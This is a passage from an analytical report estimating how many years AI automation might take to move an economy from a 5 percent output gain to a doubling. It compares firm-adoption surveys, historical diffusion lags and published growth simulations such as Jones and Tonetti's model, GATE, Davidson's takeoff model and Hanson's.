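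Nobody has measured how widely task difficulties vary, so this report uses its own example. With σ = 0.5 and displaced workers idle, the output formula gives a 5 percent gain when machines have unlimited output in 4.8 percent of tasks, and a doubling when they have it in 50 percent. The example assumes that difficulties are spread evenly over six powers of ten, so the hardest task is a million times as hard to automate as the easiest. Each tenfold fall in cost then lets machines do another sixth of all tasks, and going from 4.8 to 50 percent takes 2.7 tenfold falls. The table also includes a narrower and a wider spread.

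| Spread of difficulty | Costs fall tenfold a year | Costs halve every year | Costs halve every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 powers of ten | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 13.5 years |
| 6 powers of ten | 2.7 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| 9 powers of ten | 4.1 years | 13.5 years | 41 years |

The first column is close to the measured fall in AI prices, but those prices leave out the cost of people checking the work and of any equipment the task needs. Wages matter less. If wages double between the two points, firms automate sooner, and the interval shortens by however long machine costs take to halve, so the 9 years in the middle would become 8.

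### An S-curve and a fifteen-year transition

Latham-Proença assumes that task difficulties cluster around a middle value instead of spreading evenly. In his version, the logarithm of difficulty has a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve, so the share of tasks that machines do follows an S-curve over time.

At σ = 0.5, the level gain equals the automated share divided by the share left to people. On a logistic curve that ratio grows by a constant factor every year, so the simple rule, ln(20) / ln(r), holds exactly. The interval is about half the time machines take to go from 5 to 95 percent of the tasks.

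Latham-Proença's central guess is that the whole transition will take 15 years in rich countries. He thinks AI research and software-heavy industries could change within a few years, and he allows roughly another decade for construction, power, factories, regulation and reorganisation. He holds the number "loosely" and shows results for transitions of 5 to 30 years.

His calculator calculates growth from automation without using σ. In it, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 18 percent as machines take over the remaining human tasks. The 18 percent comes from Korinek and Suh's scenarios. The last column below shows the interval calculated from his equations.

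| Length of the transition | Interval at σ = 0.5 | Interval on Latham-Proença's growth path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 15 years | 7.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 30 years | 15.3 years | 12.1 years |

The match in the middle row is a coincidence. In the top row, machines do everything after five years, but because he limits growth to 18 percent, GDP takes another two years to reach twice its no-AI level. The result also depends on how many human tasks machines can eventually take over. If they take over only half, growth levels off at 7.7 percent, and the 15-year transition gives an interval of about 13 years.

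Fifteen years looks optimistic given another of his assumptions. When he checks the delay for poor countries, he has machine costs halving every three years, which is a 32-fold fall in 15 years. For the transition to finish in that time, tasks at the 5th and 95th percentiles of difficulty could differ only by a factor of 32. That seems very narrow for an economy that includes both filing invoices and rewiring old houses. With a wider range, costs would have to fall much faster or the transition would have to last longer. He doesn't claim to know how fast costs will fall or how much task difficulty varies, and says he chose the length directly because he doubts that anyone can measure them well enough.

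### Fixed and gradual delays

Now suppose firms adopt a machine some years after it becomes worth buying. If the delay is three years for every task, both of Barak's points arrive three years late and the interval doesn't change. If the delay varies,

interval = interval without delays + (delay at the doubling − delay at the 5 percent point)

Software companies might need two years to adopt a tool, while hospitals and builders might need seven. If software supplies the first 5 percent and the doubling can't happen until hospitals and builders adopt the tool, the five-year difference lengthens the interval from 2.7 years to 7.7.

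Latham-Proença's model leaves out the one-off costs of adoption, which could cause delays like these. A firm that must spend a million dollars retraining staff and rebuilding its systems won't do it to save a few cents per task. Fast price declines can even encourage firms to wait, since a rival may buy the same equipment a year later for half the price.

Firms in the same industry don't all adopt AI at once. If AI could do every task from today, and adoption took ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent along a logistic curve, the share of tasks that firms had automated would take 6.8 years to go from 4.8 to 50 percent. Better AI wouldn't shorten this, because AI could already do every task. On any logistic curve, going from 4.8 to 50 percent takes 0.68 times as long as going from 10 to 90 percent.

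If AI can do only 60 percent of tasks, the same adoption curve gives an interval of 9.2 years. The economy doubles only when firms have adopted five sixths of the possible uses, and the last of those uses come from the slowest firms.

Slow adoption by some firms may not hold back the whole economy, because a company that automates early can cut its prices and take their customers. This works best where one company can serve a whole country, as in software or insurance. It works less well in plumbing, where even a firm with excellent AI can't take every job in the next state.

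### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of about 200,000 firms whether they use AI. Until late 2025, it asked only about use in producing goods or services. The think tank EIG reports that the share of firms saying yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share jumped to about 17 percent. The change in wording caused that jump, so the two series can't be joined.

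*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, based on the new question. The share was 22 percent by the end of July 2026, according to Tran (2026) in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*.

Other surveys find much higher use. The New York Fed surveys firms in New York and northern New Jersey every August. Its *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that use rose in two years from 25 to 61 percent among service firms and from 16 to 51 percent among manufacturers. The consulting firm McKinsey surveys organisations around the world. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.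 Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

Much of the disagreement between surveys of AI use comes from which firms they sample. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare a Census figure of 17 percent with a McKinsey figure of 88 percent for any use of AI. They note that McKinsey's sample isn't representative and includes many large corporations, while nearly all American firms are small. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises one estimate from 18 percent to 32 percent.

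As with time horizons, how fast adoption rises matters more than its level. The table's estimates come from a logistic curve fitted through the first and last figures of each series. These rough calculations, made for this report, assume that everyone eventually adopts AI.

| Measure of adoption | Change | Years from 10 to 90% | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | 4.6% to 10% in 20 months | 9 | 6 years |
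| US firms, new Census question | 18% to 22% in 7 months | 10 | 7 years |
| Large organisations scaling agents | 27% to 40% in a year | 7.5 | 5 years |
| New York area service firms | 25% to 61% in two years | 5.7 | 3.9 years |
| New York area manufacturers | 16% to 51% in two years | 5.2 | 3.5 years |

Ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for American firms overall, though a four-point rise between rounded figures could fit anything from about 8 to 14 years. Short stretches of this data have misled people before. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that business adoption was flatlining shortly before the Census figures began rising again.

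Firms' plans don't suggest a sudden change in AI use. These plans have been fairly good forecasts so far. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. In July 2026, firms' answers implied a rise of only 3 percentage points over the following six months. But firms can't easily plan for products that don't exist yet.

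### Having AI and using it for much

A firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses a chatbot to draft emails. In the New York Fed's survey, the median share of workers using AI at firms that had adopted it was 17 percent in services and 7 percent in manufacturing. Tran cites a Census survey from February in which about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks listed. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent of them used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations.

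GDP depends on the share of tasks that firms automate, and none of these surveys measures that share over time. It could grow faster than the number of firms using AI. If twice as many firms use AI and each uses it for twice as many tasks, total use quadruples, and the intervals in the table are too long. If firms adopt AI quickly but don't change how they work, the intervals are too short. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) somewhat supports the second case. The executives surveyed call adoption widespread but shallow, and measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains they perceive.

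Firms' reasons for not using AI only partly fit the cost-threshold model. In the New York Fed's survey, cost was among the least common reasons. About half of the non-adopters said AI didn't suit their kind of work, over a third worried about privacy or security, and about a third lacked staff with the right skills. Poor suitability fits the model, because a machine that does a job badly is expensive after adjusting for quality. Privacy and skills fit less well. For example, a firm without skilled staff would still have to train or hire them if tokens became cheaper.

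### Computers and electricity

Older technologies took longer. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but Baily and colleagues note that the surge in productivity from information technology came some fifty years later. Firms first had to buy other equipment and reorganise. Because computers didn't have much effect on GDP for most of those fifty years, the delay is better evidence about how long AI might take to reach its first few percent of GDP than about how long the economy would then take to double.

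The same caution applies to the best-known estimates of adoption lags, by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Latham-Proença reports their averages for the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country: 42 years across 25 technologies, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. An arrival lag is mostly a fixed delay, which doesn't change the length of the interval. How intensively people use the technology afterwards does change it. Comin and Mestieri find that arrival lags have shrunk over two centuries, while differences between countries in intensity of use have widened.

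Electricity took seventy years to reach British and American factories and homes. The same logistic rule gives an interval of roughly 23 years if that period covers the rise from 1 to 99 percent of users, and roughly 48 years if it covers only the rise from 10 to 90 percent.

AI has so far spread more like computers than electricity. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI as spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. Generative AI needs no new wiring, and most office workers already have a device that can run it.

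### When unused ability is released at once

Slow adoption could also shorten the interval. Barak mentions the possibility of a "sudden unlocking of latent capabilities". If AI became able to do every task while firms had automated only 4.8 percent of them, the interval would then depend only on how fast firms caught up. If a new product made adoption fast enough to go from 10 to 90 percent in two years, the economy would double in about 1.4 years.

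In the formula for delays, this means the delay is shorter at the doubling than at the start. If firms take 4 years to adopt the first tasks and 2 years to adopt the later ones, an interval of 9 years becomes 7.

The delay would most plausibly shrink if firms could use AI with little reorganisation. Today a firm often has to redesign a process around what a chatbot can and can't do. An agent that used the firm's existing software, read its files and asked colleagues questions could start much as a new employee does. Competition could also speed adoption, since a firm whose rivals had halved their costs by using AI would have little choice but to adopt it too.

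Latham-Proença considers the objection that the historical lags behind his delays come from technologies with ordinary payoffs. He accepts that enormous returns should speed up adoption where firms have lacked a reason to hurry. Such returns would do little where power, skills or the machines themselves are in short supply.

New methods may also be spreading more slowly between firms. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues of four decades of American company data. The study disputes the view that ideas are getting harder to find, because it finds that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to and still turn ideas into growth about as well. Something common to all firms is slowing their growth, but the study doesn't identify the cause. EIG conjectures that one cause is the slower spread of ideas from leading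 companies to the rest.

One reader of the EIG essay replied that AI systems can pass on everything they have learned by copying their weights, the numbers that store it, which takes seconds. This differs from earlier technologies, which each person had to learn separately. Copying removes the delay in learning a method, but a hospital would still need a regulator's approval and a factory would still need the machines.

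### Robots and construction

Physical work is likely to lag behind office work. Barak expects robot costs to fall more slowly than AI prices, because factories have to build each robot and owners can't redeploy it as easily as software. He sees no clear reason why the complexity of tasks that robots can do should grow much more slowly, but knows of no data on it. In McKinsey's survey, 12 percent of respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

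Suppose, in the cost-threshold example, that a third of all tasks are desk work, where costs fall tenfold a year, and two thirds are physical. Both kinds have difficulties spread over six powers of ten, and firms adopt without delay. If robot costs halve every year, the interval is about 5 years. If they halve every three years, it is about 14. In either case, machines take over the last of the desk work in year six. With the slower fall in robot costs, they have by then reached only 40 percent of all tasks. The rest of the doubling has to come from robots, so faster progress in software would hardly shorten the interval.

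Robots that cost less than workers still take time to build. A fleet of one million that doubled every year would need more than six and a half years to reach 100 million. Data centres, power stations and mines also take time to build, and several of them have to expand together.

Latham-Proença's model puts a number on how fast machines could multiply if they did all the work, including making more machines:

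growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − wear and tear

The 18 percent growth rate that Latham-Proença borrows from Korinek and Suh assumes that a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, that a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and that the economy invests 56 percent of its output. If growth jumped from 2 to 18 percent overnight, the interval from AI's first few percent of GDP to a doubled economy would be about four years. If the economy invested only 25 percent of its output in the same machines, it would grow 2.5 percent a year, barely faster than now. Investing 25 percent would be enough for 18 percent growth if a dollar of machines produced 92 cents a year and only a twentieth of them wore out. Latham-Proença says he has no credible estimate of what a fully automated stock of robots, factories and power systems would produce.

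## What full simulations give for the same interval

The calculations so far change one part of the economy and hold most of the rest constant. A full simulation works out year by year how much automation raises output, how much of the extra output people invest, and how much further automation that investment brings. This is more realistic but requires more assumptions. In the published simulations, going from a 5 percent to a 100 percent level gain takes anywhere from about three years to about sixty.

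### The model by Jones and Tonetti

The slowest results come from Jones and Tonetti, who fit their simulation to their own history of automation since 1950. In the March 2026 version, firms automate a task as soon as a machine costs less than a worker. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Wages then rise relative to the cost of machines, so firms automate more tasks, and the larger economy spends more on research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

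Several assumptions slow this loop down. The elasticity σ is 0.3, so tasks that people still do strongly limit output. Ideas get harder to find (φ is −2), so research spending has to grow by 3 percent for every 1 percent of steady growth in ideas. People become only 0.5 percent more productive each year at the tasks they keep. The economy invests 20 percent of its output in machines and buildings, however profitable they become.

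Jones and Tonetti simulate two rates of machine improvement. In the slower run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have across American business since 1950. In the faster run, the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, the same as in computer manufacturing.

### If past trends continue

In the slower run, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, forty years after the simulation starts, income is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady 2 percent growth. Extending the path puts income 5 percent above that steady-growth level in the mid-2040s and at double that level shortly after 2100, about 60 years later.

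Nobody knows whether machines will eventually be able to do every task, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If machines can do everything, growth explodes, though in a February talk they put infinite income about two centuries away. If people always keep a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the 0.5 percent a year at which people improve. In the middle case, their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so we couldn't tell from the next few decades of growth figures which one the economy is on.

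The exact numbers keep changing, but the slower run has stayed slow in every version. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti had income 19 percent above its old trend by 2060 instead of 13 percent, and they warned readers to expect revisions.

### If every machine improves as computers did

The faster run looks very different. The table shows growth in income per person from the March paper and from a later run that Jones presented in slides on 1 May 2026.

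| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

The last column matches the 13 percent growth by 2040 that Bayesian Investor reports. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

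The hyperbolic growth formula converts these figures into an interval. Growth goes from 6.1 to 9.6 percent in ten years, so the feedback strength is

ε = (1/0.061 − 1/0.096) / 10 ≈ 0.6

At that strength, going from 5 to 30 percent growth takes (1/0.6) × (1/0.05 − 1/0.30), or about 28 years. In the formula, income becomes infinite in about 2057, as it does in the simulation. The May figures also give a strength of 0.6. The newer run starts with higher growth, but its feedback is no stronger, so going from 5 to 30 percent still takes about 28 years.

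Income goes from 5 percent above its old trend to twice that trend sooner, in about 15 years on the March figures and 13 on the May figures. Growth is still below 10 percent a year at that point. Someone waiting for explosive growth would therefore call this transition slow long after AI had doubled the economy.

The dates in the faster run are already wrong. It starts in 2020 with growth jumping from 2 percent to more than 4, which didn't happen. But Jones and Tonetti present it as an extreme case, and the interval doesn't depend on the start date. If machines began to improve this quickly in 2030, both of Barak's points would come ten years later.

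Conversable Economist concludes from Jones's essay that AI's effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two. That fits the slower run but not the faster one, in which income is already 40 percent above its old trend after ten years.

### Why even the explosion is slow

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, Φ, which measures increasing returns. If output rises by 1 percent, research spending also rises by 1 percent, which in the long run adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Φ is the percentage by which those extra ideas raise output again, once the economy has built the extra machines it can now afford. Each round of the loop adds less than the last if Φ is below 1 and more if Φ is above 1, in which case growth eventually explodes, even with a constant population.

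Their formula is

Φ = (λ / (1 − φ)) × (θₗ + θₖ × s / (1 − s))

The first part is the third of a percent, since λ, the return to research spending, is 1 and φ is −2. When ideas increase by 1 percent, people become θₗ percent more productive and machines θₖ percent. Capital's share of income, s, settles at about 36 percent. In both runs θₗ is 0.5, but θₖ is 4.13 in the slower run and 9.96 in the faster one, so Φ is 0.95 in the slower run and 2.06 in the faster one.

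The 0.95 is very close to the threshold. With Φ below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, this gives 19 percent a year, but the economy takes far longer than a century to get near it. (The paper's printed parameters would make capital's share 41 percent and push Φ above 1. Two of them seem to have changed places in its table, because swapping them reproduces the 36 percent and both values of Φ.)

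Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way to estimate Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the automation rate, 0.5 percent is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity and 3 percent is total GDP growth. The historical rate of 1.7 percent gives a Φ of about 1, and the 4 percent rate in computer manufacturing gives about 2. If ChatGPT's estimate of the historical rate were twice the true rate, Φ would be about 0.6 and growth would eventually settle at 1.3 percent a year instead of 19 percent. With the original rate and a σ of 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. We therefore can't determine from the data whether past trends lead to an explosion in the very long run. All of these cases are slow for the next few decades, though.

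With a Φ of 2.06, income takes nearly 40 years to become infinite in the full simulation. A one-equation version of the model gives a shorter time. In that version, growth rises by Φ − 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in output, so the feedback strength is 1.06. Starting from 4.2 percent growth, income would become infinite in 1 / (1.06 × 0.042) years, which Jones and Tonetti round to 23. The feedback strength that fits the full simulation's path is only about 0.6.

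They attribute the delay to weak links that take decades to automate. The fixed investment rate probably contributes too. Φ describes an economy in which capital keeps up with output. When the economy grows at 3 percent a year, investing 20 percent of output maintains a capital stock worth two and a half years of output. At 30 percent growth, the same rate maintains only about seven months' worth, so each machine has to support far more production. People who expected 30 percent growth would surely invest more than 20 percent.

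### Is automation too slow in the model?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, attributes the slow growth in Jones's results almost entirely to the low σ, not to the automation rate. But his own forecast of at least 30 percent growth by 2040 depends mainly on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's formula suggests that the automation rate, x, matters more than σ. In their model, automation adds about x / (1 − σ) to growth. Raising σ from 0.2, the value McCluskey gives for Jones's model, to 0.5 increases that contribution by 60 percent. Raising x from 1.7 percent to the 9.5 percent of Barak's milder case makes it more than five times as large. With σ at 0.3, an x of 9.5 percent is enough for growth of about 14 percent a year, before any acceleration. So McCluskey is right to concentrate on x, but σ does not explain the slow result.

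He predicts that Jones's model would agree with him if it used his assumptions. We can check this roughly by supposing that robots can do every task from 2030. Growth then equals the rate at which new machines add to output, minus wear and tear, plus the rate at which machines improve. Jones and Tonetti's model has a 20 percent investment rate, 5 percent wear and 40 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital, so growth would be 3 percent a year without better machines.

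If machines also improve by 10 percent a year, as in the faster run, growth starts at 13 percent and reaches 30 percent after about 11 years, in 2041. If they improve by 4.1 percent a year, as in the slower run, reaching 30 percent takes about 33 years. Doubling the investment rate would cut the 11 years to about four and a half. McCluskey's forecast roughly fits the model, but only if physical machines improve as fast as computers have or investment rises a lot. Faster research, which this check leaves out, would also shorten the time.

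The remaining disagreement is about when robots will arrive. McCluskey believes this explains nearly all the difference between his forecast and Jones's, since he reads the slower run as implying the 2040s or later instead of 2030. He thinks robot software already learns well enough and mostly needs more computing power and data, while the hardware needs fairly ordinary engineering. He cites two robot-learning systems, ALOHA Unleashed and π0, in which better software made up for limited hardware. Skill on selected tasks is some evidence for his view, but it doesn't show how much an hour of reliable work in an unfamiliar house would cost.

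Jones gives self-driving cars as a counterexample in his slides. Driverless cars competed on a desert course in the 2005 DARPA race, and more than twenty years later the change is still gradual, even though driving is a fairly uniform task and the rewards for automating it are enormous. McCluskey could reply that those cars used narrow systems built for one job, whereas AI that transfers what it learns between tasks is about a decade old. That difference is real, but Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show how much it matters.

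### Coey's objections

Coey objects that nothing in the January version of the model is specific to AI. All ideas go into a single stock, so the model can't represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves everything else. He also doubts that relationships measured over forty years or more will still hold with AI. For example, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, ideas may not get harder to find as quickly as before. He doesn't argue that the model's automation rate is too low.

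Assuming that discovery is easier changes the long-run outcome but does not make growth fast over the next few decades. Raising φ from −2 to −1 increases Φ in the slower run from 0.95 to about 1.4, which makes growth explode. But the one-equation version still puts infinite income more than a century away, because growth of 2 percent a year feeds the loop slowly.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, which would matter sooner than his other proposal. They could do a task alongside people and machines, and their number would depend on how much the economy invested in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines already replace people completely at an automated task, so a digital worker could be counted as another machine. But the model's capital stock grows only as fast as investing a fixed fifth of output allows, while the world's stock of AI chips has roughly tripled in a year. If AI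 can do the tasks that hold output back, this faster growth in the workforce could shorten the interval from decades to years.

Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and that "It takes a model to beat a model". Jones and Tonetti have a model that reproduces seventy years of growth. Jones accepts that growth may well accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Seventy years of data are good evidence that rapid progress at some tasks doesn't speed up the whole economy, but weaker evidence about a technology that might improve at nearly all tasks at once.

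### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes close to what Coey asked for. In this model, investment in chips, better hardware and better software increases "effective compute", the amount of computing after allowing for more efficient algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over new tasks and run more digital workers on the tasks it already does. The economy grows as a result, which pays for more compute.

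GATE has bottlenecks too. Building chips or ordinary capital quickly costs extra, and energy and waste heat limit computing. By default, σ, which measures how easily one task replaces another, is about 0.6, compared with 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti. GATE assumes that a single planner chooses all investment, knows how AI will develop and aims to give consumers the most benefit over time.

With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped develop the model, write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they think this is extremely unlikely to happen. They say the model should give qualitative insights, not precise forecasts. They were surprised by how few tasks AI has to take over before growth speeds up. Growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of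 them.

These shares of tasks don't show how long the transition takes. Suppose that labour earns 60 percent of income, AI has unlimited output in its tasks, and the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. At GATE's σ, automating 30 percent of labour tasks raises GDP by about 70 percent in total, before any new investment in other capital. Growth above 20 percent at that point is possible only because AI is taking over tasks so quickly. On the same assumptions, GDP is 5 percent higher when AI does 3 percent of labour tasks and twice as high when it does 37 percent, so the interval is mainly the time AI takes to go from 3 to 37 percent.

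Potlogea and Ho don't give that time, but their growth rates imply a rough answer. If an economy grew by 23 percent a year instead of 3, its output would go from 5 percent to 100 percent above the slower path in 3.6 years. At 30 percent growth, it would take 2.8 years. If Cunningham's date of 2035 for 30 percent growth is right, growth would take longer to reach the explosive threshold, but no more than about ten years from the simulation's start.

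To test the result, Potlogea and Ho added three things that should slow growth. In their model, AI companies don't capture all the benefits of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth still comes around the point where AI can do all tasks. At a constant 12 percent, the interval would be just under eight years, and it would be shorter if growth kept rising.

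The weakest part of GATE is investment. The model's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, which is a fiftieth as much and covers several years. Assuming that investors are uncertain and capture less of the benefits lowers the planner's figure only to about 15 percent of output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so even a huge investment pays off if AI can soon do their work. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual plans as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much a reason to doubt the model's timing, because its fast growth depends on that spending and real investors don't have the planner's knowledge.

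Sceptics point out that GATE leaves out slow adoption by firms and treats physical tasks the same way as office work, with no need to build robots. Some AI researchers find it too cautious because it leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI and doesn't allow software to improve itself explosively while the economy grows at a normal pace. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the effect on other research and explains that including it would often produce infinite growth, which the planner's calculation can't handle. Adding more bottlenecks could slow growth in the model, but Potlogea and Ho worry that at some point this means choosing the answer in advance. They conclude that explosive growth is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain.

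### Davidson's compute-centric model

GATE's link between compute and automation resembles one in Tom Davidson's earlier *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that could do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that could readily do 20 percent of them. In his model, companies close this gap by spending more on training and by improving chips and algorithms, and AI does a growing share of that research.

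His median time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks was about three years, with a 25 percent chance of less than one year and an 80 percent chance of less than ten. If the computing power used for training quadruples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and covers a factor of 10,000 in 3.7 years. AI's help with research only has to shorten that slightly to bring it down to three years.

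The result depends heavily on the 10,000, which nobody has measured. If the true ratio were 100 million, the same growth would take twice as long. *GATE* adds two warnings that apply to both models. A single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish a more efficient way of doing old tasks from a breakthrough that makes new ones possible. Very large training runs may also hit limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations, however many chips a company buys.

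Davidson's two points describe what AI can do, but under favourable conditions they are close to Barak's. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.5, unlimited output in a fifth of cognitive tasks raises GDP by 7 percent, or by about 15 percent if the freed workers move to other tasks. The earlier figures for all cognitive tasks were 50 percent if the workers don't move and 100 percent if they do. The economy therefore doubles within Davidson's three years only if firms adopt AI immediately and the workers freed from a third of the economy's work move to other tasks in that time.

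### Korinek and Suh, and Hanson

Korinek and Suh assume that full automation arrives in twenty years in one scenario and five in the other. According to Cunningham's summary, output grows rapidly once there are enough machines to replace people, and wages fall by about 85 percent, to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Cunningham reports growth of about 18 percent for the slower, twenty-year scenario and a doubling of output every four years for the faster, five-year one. The two rates are nearly the same, since an economy growing at 18 percent doubles in 4.2 years. Faster automation makes growth speed up sooner but hardly changes how fast a fully automated economy grows. If growth rises in a straight line from 2 to 18 percent, the interval is about ten years in the slower scenario and a little over five in the faster one. If growth jumps at the end instead, the interval is 4.4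 years in both.

Growth never becomes explosive in these scenarios, but even 18 percent growth requires a lot of saving. Latham-Proença's economy invests 56 percent of its output. If it invested only 20 percent, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, its machines would wear out as fast as people replaced them and the economy would not grow.

The economist Robin Hanson had described much of this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers get steadily cheaper and at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, they replace people, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, and economic growth rises by a factor of ten or more. Hanson uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, so no human task is a strict bottleneck.

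If growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent, the interval would be 2.8 years. Jones and Tonetti's low σ is a good reason to doubt such a sudden change while people still do essential work. It is a weaker objection once machines can do every job, since Korinek and Suh get rapid growth even with σ below 1. But Hanson treats falling computer prices as given, so we can't use his model to estimate how long machines would take to reach that point.

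### The intervals compared

Only Davidson published the interval shown for his model. The other intervals are calculated from published growth rates using the arithmetic above. They run from a 5 percent to a 100 percent level gain unless the table gives other endpoints.

| Simulation | Assumption that produces the result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | Machines take over tasks at the historical rate, with σ at 0.3 and 20% of output invested | About 60 years |
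| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like machines | All machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, with the same σ and investment | About 15 years, or 28 from 5% to 30% growth |
| Jones, May 2026 run | The same, with higher growth at the start | About 13 years, or 28 from 5% to 30% growth |
| *GATE*, default settings | A planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI, and σ is about 0.6 | 3 to 4 years |
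| *GATE*, with the three additions | Less investment, and displaced workers stay idle | Up to 8 years |
| Davidson (2023) | A 10,000-fold rise in effective compute takes AI from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years between those two points |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Machines can do all work by a chosen date, and very high investment brings growth to 18% | 4 to 10 years |
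| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 years | The same, with an earlier date | 4 to 5 years |
| Hanson (2001) | Cheap computers replace people at most jobs, and growth jumps from 3% to 30% | 2.8 years |
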